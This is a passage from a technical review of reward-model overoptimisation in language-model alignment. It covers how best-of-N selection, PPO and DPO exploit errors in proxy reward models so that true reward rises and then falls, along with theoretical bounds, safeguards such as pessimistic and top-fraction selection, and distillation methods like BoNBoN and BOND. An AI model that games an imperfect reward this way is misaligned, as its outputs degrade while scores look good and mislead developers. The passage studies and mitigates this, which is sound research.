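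Independent Gaussian noise makes the true reward grow in proportion to $d$, which would explain the term with $a$ but not the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the distribution shift described in the previous section. Kwa and colleagues similarly think the errors in the 2022 experiment probably depended on quality, because the reward models they tested had light tails.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt changes erratically as the number of draws increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", selection from 10 draws returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it returned a description of a tornado, with a higher score from the small reward model but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

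Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Best-of-N's divergence grows only with $\log N$, while PPO's, without a penalty, grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting either score.

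The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against the small reward model's score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher score than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward. Best-of-N does less optimisation at any practical $N$, so it often stops before gold reward begins to decline. The results therefore do not show that it is inherently safer.

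In this experiment, the KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect was much like stopping the training early. The team warns that this result may depend heavily on the PPO settings, which were mostly defaults. Another limitation is that the gold model had the same architecture as the models it was meant to judge. It may have shared some of their mistakes, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

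Khalaf and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with other models. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on preference labels from a larger "gold" reward model, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as N increased. In others, the small model's scores matched the gold model's so poorly that taking a single answer from the base policy, without any selection, worked best.

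Declines seem much rarer with stronger reward models and ordinary numbers of draws. *Whether or Where?* tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth was no worse than average. All six exceptions were in code generation. In one, with Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start, by a total of 8 to 17 points. One of these used Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores had looked light-tailed on chat answers. These results don't show what would happen beyond 32 draws.

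### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one for the attainable gain, which grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the base policy. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Allowing more divergence is useless if the data are too few, and so is collecting more data if the policy has to stay close to the base policy.

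The theory treats answers as independent draws with Gaussian true rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of all the answers is relevant to any given prompt. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, about $2pM$ of them at most are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. Even a perfect reading of the data can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of $n$ Gaussian draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. Together with the usual limit on what a given KL divergence can gain, this yields

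$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The paper also constructs a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. The dataset compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. The bound grows very slowly with the amount of data. With $p = 1$ and no limit on divergence, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats more divergence, which for best-of-N means roughly twice as many draws.

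The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, with 300 per prompt, so larger datasets covered more prompts. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any $N$. For the smallest reward model, they fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to ten such peaks.

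| Peak gain as a linear function of | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They hardly separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for this model, because over this range $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a linear function of $\log M$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 and 0.972.

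The paper reports nearly the same fits for best-of-N and for KL-regularised training, but it simulated the training by reweighting sampled answers rather than training any policies. The agreement was therefore shown only for the tilted policy, not for policies trained with PPO.

The theory also differs from the experiment more than the close fit suggests. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model is useful only because it generalises to new answers. The gold scores were also not Gaussian on the four prompts the researchers checked. The law is therefore best read as a good empirical summary with a suggestive explanation. It describes the height of the peak but does not predict how fast the true reward falls afterwards.

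### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it may have the same problem because it learns an implicit reward from a limited set of comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

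For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, the models were often at their best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the least affected of the three methods. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-N curve, so the data do not favour either shape.

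This probably happens because the loss constrains only the answers in the dataset, as the three-answer example in an earlier section illustrated. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a simple network on a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the pair. Best-of-N cannot fail in this way because it draws only from the base policy.

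*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) has since made this explanation more precise by proving that DPO's loss also follows from a different training problem, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The penalty on one answer is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is its new probability divided by its old one. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$, when the answer has about 37% of its original probability. In the full KL divergence, the terms for all the other answers offset this incentive to lower the probability. Without them, if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, every solution gives both the preferred and the rejected answer at most 37% of their original probability. The proof shows that both problems lead to the same loss, but not that DPO always reaches such a solution. Changing the penalty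 so that it is lowest at $t = 1$ removes the incentive to lower both probabilities.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always harmful. In the 2024 experiments, the win rate at first improved as that probability fell, and declined only later. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, offer a reason. They compared token probabilities before and after DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that a few tokens account for much of the drop. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but in a typical answer the worst-affected token's fell by about 10, making that token some 22,000 times less likely. One such token is enough to make the whole answer very improbable, even if the model's other choices barely change. Adding a loss term that preserves the pair's total probability reduced these extreme drops and improved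 the trained model's answers.

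## Choosing N and guarding selection against reward-model errors

A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates. A developer using best-of-N therefore can't search more widely without also relying more on the reward model's highest scores. Recent theory describes how to balance the two, and several other selection rules let developers adjust them separately.

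### The best number of draws

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this balance for a single prompt. They compare the mean true reward of the selected answer with that of some better policy $\pi^*$ and call the shortfall regret. It depends on two quantities besides $N$. One is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

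The other is a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

It measures how much likelier $\pi^*$ makes its own answers, on average, than the base policy does. If the base policy is right once in 16 draws and $\pi^*$ is the same policy restricted to correct answers, then $C = 16$. A high coefficient means poor coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N then satisfies

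$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows. Selecting from $N$ draws can match how often $\pi^*$ gives an answer only if $\pi^*$ is at most about $N$ times likelier than the base policy to give it. At most a share $C/N$ of the answers from $\pi^*$ exceed that ratio.

The second term is the loss from selecting answers by inaccurate scores. Suppose the reward model overrates the top-scoring 1% of answers by 0.16 and scores all others exactly. Its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is only 0.016. Best-of-4 returns an overrated answer 4% of the time, so its winner's score is on average 0.006 too high. Best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time, and the average excess is 0.10. In general, the expected error of the winner's score is at most $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square of the ratio $\pi^{(N)}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and this root-mean-square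 is never more than $\sqrt N$.

The two terms are equal at $N = (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.016$, $N$ is 100 draws and each term is 0.16. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a regret much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.064 in this example. The ratio between the two guarantees grows as reward models improve. If $\varepsilon$ falls to an eighth, the best possible guarantee does too, but the guarantee for best-of-N falls only to a quarter because it scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

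A matching lower bound shows that a better proof could not improve this slower rate. For every $N$, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N has regret of at least order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. As stated, the theorem allows the difficult case to depend on $N$. No formula that sets $N$ from error and coverage alone can therefore guarantee a better rate, but a developer who can measure the true reward might still find an $N$ that does better on a particular task.

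Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method when no answer is much more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the base policy. The relevant coefficient is the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which can be far above the average. For example, if 999 of every 1,000 answers drawn from $\pi^*$ are twice as likely as under the base policy and the other is 1,000 times as likely, the average ratio is about 3 and the largest is 1,000. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, the average and largest ratios are the same, because the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The disadvantage of best-of-N should therefore appear mainly on tasks with many grades of quality.

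### Inference-time pessimism

To close the gap, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Pessimism here means giving less credit to high scores on answers where the reward model may be unreliable. The algorithm has a parameter $\beta$ that controls the strength of selection separately from $N$. For scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
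2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0,\, \hat r(y_i) - \lambda)$ over the candidates equals $\beta$.
3. Give each answer the weight $w_i = \max(0,\, \hat r(y_i) - \lambda)/\beta$, so that the average weight is 1.
4. Go through the answers in turn and accept each with probability $w_i/M$, where $M = (1-\lambda)/\beta$ is the weight that a perfect score would have. Return the first accepted answer.

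For the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 with $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.4, because two scores exceed it, by 0.3 and 0.1, and these sum to $4\beta$. The weights are 3, 0, 1 and 0, and $M$ is 6, so the algorithm accepts the best answer with probability 1/2 and the second-best with probability 1/6. If a long series of draws had this mix of scores, three-quarters of the accepted answers would score 0.7 and a quarter would score 0.5. When the algorithm accepts nothing, it returns an ordinary draw, but in the experiments the team used the best-of-N answer instead.

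The weights come from a training objective with a different penalty. In place of the KL divergence, it uses the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the marginal penalty for raising an answer's ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ grows in proportion to $\rho$, so the optimal ratio is linear in the score, $(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$, cut off at zero. With the KL penalty, the marginal penalty grows only with $\log \rho$, so the optimal ratio is exponential in the score. At $\beta = 0.05$, the $\chi^2$ optimum makes no answer more than 21 times as likely as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while the KL optimum, the tilted policy, has no such cap.

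The $\chi^2$ penalty also restrains the very quantity that determines how much harm errors can do. For any policy, the average error on its own answers satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat r - r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{\big(1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Under best-of-N, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon^2$ is about $N/2$, so it grows with every draw. InferenceTimePessimism instead uses $\beta$ to fix the target policy, and more draws only make the output match that policy more closely.

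The method then guarantees regret of at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \varepsilon^2/\beta$ once $N$ exceeds roughly $1/\beta$. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal, and the total then matches the best possible rate. In the example with $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.016$, $\beta$ is 0.004 and each term is 0.064, but the method needs at least 250 draws instead of 100. True reward can still fall as $N$ increases if it started above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

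### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). For each question and base policy, they drew about 20,000 answers and repeatedly sampled from this pool. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy, in percent, compared with a single draw. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models and ArmoRM the largest.

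| Base policy | OASST: best-of-8,192 | OASST: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than not selecting, and pessimism turned the losses into small gains. With the strong one, best-of-N was better than pessimism for all four policies, considerably so for Mistral. The pattern was similar for Mistral on MATH. With OASST, best-of-N gave −20% and pessimism gave +10%, while with ArmoRM they gave +102% and +91%.

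The scores for one GSM8K question partly explain this. The highest ArmoRM score for a wrong answer was lower than the highest score for a correct one, so with enough draws best-of-N would always return a correct answer, and selecting more cautiously could only do harm. A preliminary test on 128 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, judged by GPT-4o-mini, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the table uses the best $\beta$ in each case but a fixed and very large $N$. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when $N$ is also well chosen, which their theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong. The experiments therefore show that pessimism protects against an excessive $N$, but they provide little evidence that it does better than choosing $N$ well.

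### Why best-of-N can also be optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N by changing both measurements. They define success as the true win rate against the base policy, and reward-model error as the share of answer pairs that the model orders wrongly:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = \Pr\nolimits_{y, y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(\hat r \text{ and } r^* \text{ disagree on which of } y, y' \text{ is better}\big)$$

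A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. Up to logarithms, the win rate of best-of-N then falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

$$N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N, \qquad \mathcal{E}_N = \sum_y \max\big(0,\; \pi^*(y) - N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The second term is the probability that $\pi^*$ would lose if each answer were capped at $N$ times its probability under the base policy. In the earlier example, where the base policy is right once in 16 draws, this term is one half at $N = 8$ and zero from $N = 16$. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to logarithmic and constant factors, no other method can guarantee a smaller shortfall than this sum at its best $N$. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is therefore optimal up to those factors, and the number of draws it needs is nearly optimal.

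This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result, because each theorem requires assumptions that the other does not. Doubling every score leaves selection and pairwise error unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. Conversely, if nearly all the answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero.

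The choice between win rate and mean reward matters just as much. Suppose that 2% of the base policy's answers are excellent, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have rewards between 0 and 0.1. A selector that always returns an excellent answer has a win rate of 99%, counting ties as half. One that always returns the best of the ordinary answers has a win rate of 98%, but its mean reward is only a tenth as high. Best-of-N is suboptimal in mean reward because of errors about rare, exceptional answers, and these errors hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not rule out a large loss in mean reward.

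They argue that win rate is usually the more natural goal, since people judge most open-ended answers by comparing them. That is reasonable for chat or creative writing, but less so when a few answers are far better or far worse than the rest and the size of the difference matters. When answers are either right or wrong, a difference in win rate is exactly half the difference in accuracy, so the dispute disappears and both theories support well-tuned best-of-N.

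Developers can't use either bound to choose $N$ for a typical reward model. The trained reward models that Razin and colleagues tested misranked 34% to 41% of the policy's own pairs. With errors that frequent, $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ exceeds 1 from three draws on, which makes the bound uninformative because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Similarly, a root-mean-square error of 0.25 brings $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ to 1 at 16 draws. Selection often works well far beyond these points because real errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way. The theory is useful because it shows what the best $N$ depends on.

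### Choosing at random from the top scores

Even a method that is optimal at the right $N$ gets worse at larger $N$, so Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that separates the strength of selection from the number of draws. It draws $N$ answers and returns one at random from the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$. With $M = 16$ and $N = 64$, it picks one of the four highest-scoring answers. When $N$ is no larger than $M$, this is best-of-N.

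As $N$ grows, the output distribution approaches the base policy restricted to the top-scoring $1/M$ of its answers. This limit exactly maximizes an objective that penalizes only probability above $M$ times the base policy's. However large $N$ is, no answer can become more than about $M$ times as likely as it is under the base policy. The bound on the shortfall in win rate becomes $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M + 1/N$, which decreases as $N$ grows.

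In the previous section's example, the reward model misjudged an unusual 1% of answers, so best-of-10,000 did worse than a single draw. Choosing at random from the top sixteenth of 10,000 answers would give an average true reward of about 1.9, because only roughly 3% of that group are unusual. The developer still has to choose $M$, and too large an $M$ causes the same problem as too large an $N$.

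This rule is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism because it needs no threshold calculation or acceptance step. Sriraman and Block also use constructed cases to prove that it can be better for win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. They offer no experiments and expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever a decline at large $N$ is not a concern.

### Other safeguards and their counterparts in training

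Most safeguards for selection closely resemble ones used in preference training, because both limit how far the output can move towards answers the reward model may have scored incorrectly.

| Safeguard in selection | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | KL penalty |
| InferenceTimePessimism | $\chi^2$ penalty, as in the preference-training method χPO |
| Random choice from the top $1/M$ | Cap on the total change in an answer's probability (PPO caps only each update) |
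| Penalty for unlikely answers | The part of the KL penalty that depends on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |
| Penalty for long answers | The same penalty in the training reward |
| Ensemble of reward models | Training on the ensemble's combined score |
| Choosing $N$ or the temperature on labelled answers | Choosing $\beta$ or the stopping point on held-out prompts |

Soft best-of-N, which picks among the candidates with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores, helps when only the very highest scores are misleading. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the score, except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. When the top 5% of answers were affected, soft selection at the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once $N$ reached about 50. The test is favourable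 to soft selection because the team knew the true reward when choosing the temperature. They also compared the two methods at the same $N$, although reducing $N$ would have avoided some of the harm.

The same team proposes a version with one setting, called best-of-Poisson. It sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$ and returns the highest-scoring candidate. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the base policy differs by at most 0.007 nats from that of the tilted policy with the same mean score. Developers can therefore use it to preview KL-regularised training at different strengths with little compute. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In the team's experiment, true reward rose and then fell as $\mu$ increased, much as it did with $N$.

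A penalty for unlikely answers adds $\gamma \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to each score before selection. It guards against strange answers that score well, but it also penalises length, because every token lowers the log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −45 and one of 400 tokens has −89. At $\gamma = 0.01$, the longer answer loses an extra 0.45 points. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, and a developer who knows that the reward model overrates long answers can subtract a fixed amount per token instead. Both penalties can discard good answers, such as a rare correct solution to a hard problem or an explanation that needs the space. Another approach favours answers that resemble the other candidates. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) note in *Best-of-Tails* that this corresponds to a penalty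 on Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how different two answers are and how their probabilities change.

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. It helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, with quality and noise equally variable, best-of-256 gains 2.00 points of true reward with one reward model and would gain 2.83 with a perfect one. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises the gain to 2.53. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is only 2.22, and adding more such models could not raise it above 2.31. Reward models trained on the same preference data from the same starting model are likely to share many errors.

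*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) generalises this to a weighted ensemble of language models and reward models, which can include the base policy's log-probability as a term. A small set of answers with known quality determines the weights, so an unreliable reward model can be given little weight. The calibrated ensemble kept improving with more samples and outperformed best-of-N with various reward models. The paper also identifies correlation between the models' errors as an important factor.

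### Tuning the strength of selection

A small labelled set can also determine $N$ directly. Khalaf and colleagues call their procedure HedgeTune. It takes answers for which both the reward model's score and the true reward are known, perhaps from an expensive judge that would be too slow for everyday use. It converts the scores to quantiles $u$ and looks for the $N$ at which a further increase no longer changes the average true reward:

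$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $Q(u)$ is the average true reward at quantile $u$. Similar conditions apply to the temperature of soft best-of-N and to $\mu$ in best-of-Poisson. In the experiments with small trained reward models, tuning found the peak when there was one.

HedgeTune relies on the theorem that the true reward has at most one peak, which the previous section showed to be false. In the counterexample, HedgeTune's equation has one solution at the first peak and another at the low point that follows, but the true reward is much higher at 1,000 draws than at either. It is safer to use the same labels to estimate the average true reward for every feasible $N$ and pick the $N$ with the highest estimate.

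The labels also have to include enough of the high-scoring answers that best-of-$N$ tends to select. With $N = 64$, half of all winners come from the top-scoring 1.1% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about 11 of those. Labelling more of the high-scoring answers, and correcting for their overrepresentation when averaging, gives a much better estimate for the same labelling effort.

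One setting tuned on many prompts can still be wrong for a particular prompt. Hsu and colleagues try to adapt the rule to each prompt from the scores alone. Their method gives a candidate the weight

$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-N, and at $\alpha = 2$ they are linear. For the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 with $\lambda = 0.2$, the exponential weights give the top answer a 63% chance and the linear weights give it 36%. The method sets $\alpha$ from how the highest scores are spaced below the maximum possible score. It moves $\alpha$ towards 2 when many answers score near the maximum, and towards 1 when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case heavy-tailed, which is nearly the opposite of how the previous section used the term, for rare, enormous errors.

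They tested the rules with up to 1,024 draws on the three mathematics and science benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, and on AlpacaFarm, a set of chat instructions. True reward typically rose and then fell under best-of-N and soft best-of-N, while the linear rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher peaks than the linear one and avoided the later decline. However, their version of the linear rule has no threshold, unlike InferenceTimePessimism, so low-scoring answers always keep some weight, which may partly explain why it stopped improving.

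The adaptive rule also needs enough draws to estimate the spacing of the top scores. This estimate can be very noisy below about 50 draws, where many people use best-of-N. The rule uses only the scores, so it cannot distinguish a cluster of high-scoring answers that are good from a cluster that shares a flaw.

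## Training a model on its own selected answers

The selection rules in the previous section repeat the search for every prompt. Best-of-N distillation moves this search into training, and the trained model can then generate the candidates for another round of training.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. As Sessa and colleagues point out, it minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the answers of the best-of-N policy:

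$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(N)}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi\big) + \text{constant}$$

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best-of-N policy minimizes the training loss. In practice, the method can work poorly. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight answers and saw only marginal improvement. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) also reports a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

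A rough calculation suggests why. The KL divergence of best-of-8 from the base policy is at most 1.2 nats, so learning to imitate the selected answers perfectly would lower the average loss by at most 1.2 nats per answer. A 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.8 has a total loss of about 45 nats, so nearly all of the loss comes from ordinary variation in wording.

If the selector is a checker that only accepts or rejects, developers can keep every accepted answer instead of one per prompt. Dai and Du note that this weights each prompt by how often the base policy solves it. With 16 samples per problem, a problem the base policy solves 75% of the time contributes 12 answers on average, one it solves 5% of the time contributes 0.8, and one it never solves contributes none.

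### Pairs of best and worst answers

The losing answers also carry information. BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, takes the best and worst of $N$ answers to each prompt and trains the model to separate them by the amount that best-of-N would. That amount follows from the best-of-N density, which multiplies an answer's base probability by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is its score quantile. The logarithm of $u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of $N$ answers and $-(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)$ for the worst. Compared with the base policy, best-of-N therefore widens the gap in log-probability between the two by an average of

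$$(N-1)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

For $N=8$ this target is 18.2 nats, a much stronger signal than the 1.2 nats available from winners alone. The loss is the squared difference between the actual widening and the target, so the developer has no penalty strength to tune.

As with DPO, a model can lower this loss by making both answers less likely. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary loss on winners, weighted so that the two parts contribute about equally. On a dialogue dataset, the resulting model beat the base policy about 85% of the time while generating only one answer per prompt. Exact best-of-8 would win 88.9% of the time, so the model kept roughly nine-tenths of the gain over 50%, about what selecting among five or six draws would give. The reward model that picked the training answers also scored the results, so the experiment tests how well the model imitates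 selection, not whether people would prefer its answers.

In the same experiments, training on pairs made from the model's own answers worked substantially better than training on the pairs that came with the datasets, even though the model was small and its answers were often poor.

### Matching the best-of-N distribution

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, combines the forward KL divergence with the backward one, which averages over the trained policy's own answers. Best-of-N is the optimum of preference training with the log-quantile as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, so minimising the backward divergence is equivalent to that training. A policy-gradient method can do this by drawing an answer from the current policy, computing the answer's log-quantile minus the KL penalty, and raising the answer's probability if the result is better than average.

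An answer's exact quantile is unknown, so BOND estimates it by drawing $k$ answers from the base policy and computing the share that score no higher. The estimate is coarse for small $k$. With $k=16$, an answer at the tenth percentile has a 19% chance of getting an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Errors also matter more at large $N$. If the true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.85, the answer's estimated probability is a third too low under best-of-8 and too low by a factor of 37 under best-of-64. Sessa and colleagues also trained a model to predict quantiles from one base-policy answer per prompt, and with $N=8$ it worked about as well as direct sampling.

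The two divergences differ in which mistakes they penalize most. Suppose that best-of-N returns each of two good answers 49.5% of the time and a bad answer 1% of the time. One imperfect policy returns all three equally often, and another returns only the first good answer.

| Policy | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers equally often | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Only the first good answer | infinite | 0.70 |

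Forward KL is lower for the first policy, although a third of its answers are bad, while backward KL is lower for the second, although it has lost a good answer. Training on a weighted sum of the two penalises both mistakes.

Sessa and colleagues tested this on XSum, a dataset of news summaries, with a T5 language model and a reward model that checks whether the source text supports the summary. For $N$ of 4, 8 and 16, they compared forward KL, backward KL and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture reduced both divergences. Its answers reached about the same log-quantiles as those from backward KL alone, while forward KL alone did worse. They presented the comparison as training curves and measured improvement with the same reward model that guided training.

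Variational best-of-N, the method of Amini and colleagues, uses PPO to minimise only the backward divergence. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model, and ran each method at several strengths. Exact best-of-N gave the best trade-offs. Among the trained models, variational best-of-N produced half of the points on the frontier, both in the plot of reward against KL divergence and in the plot of win rate against KL divergence. DPO produced 42% of the points on one plot and 10% on the other, and BoNBoN produced 4% and 7%. These shares are weaker evidence than a comparison at equal KL divergence, because they depend partly on how many settings the team tried for each method. In a separate summarisation test, variational best-of-N also achieved higher average rewards and win rates than ordinary KL-regularised training.

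### Why repetition matters

One round of distillation can at best reproduce best-of-N. A second round starts from a better policy. The probability that an answer scores no higher than $y$ is $F(y)$ under the base policy and $F(y)^N$ under the best-of-N policy. Selecting among $N$ answers from that policy raises it to the power $N$ again:

$$\big(F(y)^N\big)^N = F(y)^{N^2}$$

This is the distribution function of best-of-$N^2$. After $M$ perfect rounds, the policy is equivalent to best-of-$N^M$. Ten rounds at $N=4$ are therefore equivalent to selecting once from $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ base-policy samples, although each round draws only four answers per prompt. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of about 12.9 nats from the base policy.

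BOND distills best-of-$N$ selection with a small $N$ from a moving anchor, a copy of the policy that is updated during training. On XSum, Sessa and colleagues moved the anchor every 1,000 steps and selected among two or four answers. Training with the moving anchor kept improving, while training against the fixed base policy with $N$ of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, soonest at the smallest $N$. The trade-off between log-quantile and KL divergence was essentially the same for both methods, so the moving anchor let the policy move further along the same curve.

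J-BOND, the version designed for larger models, needs only one answer from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. For the forward part, it fine-tunes on the better of the two anchor answers. For the backward part, it gives the policy's answer a reward of $-\log 16$, or −2.77, if that answer scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. For an answer at quantile $u$ of the anchor's score distribution, this crude reward averages $-\log 16\,(1-u)^2$, which is close to the log-quantile, $\log u$, over much of the range. At the median both are −0.69, and at the tenth percentile the average reward is −2.25 and the log-quantile is −2.30.

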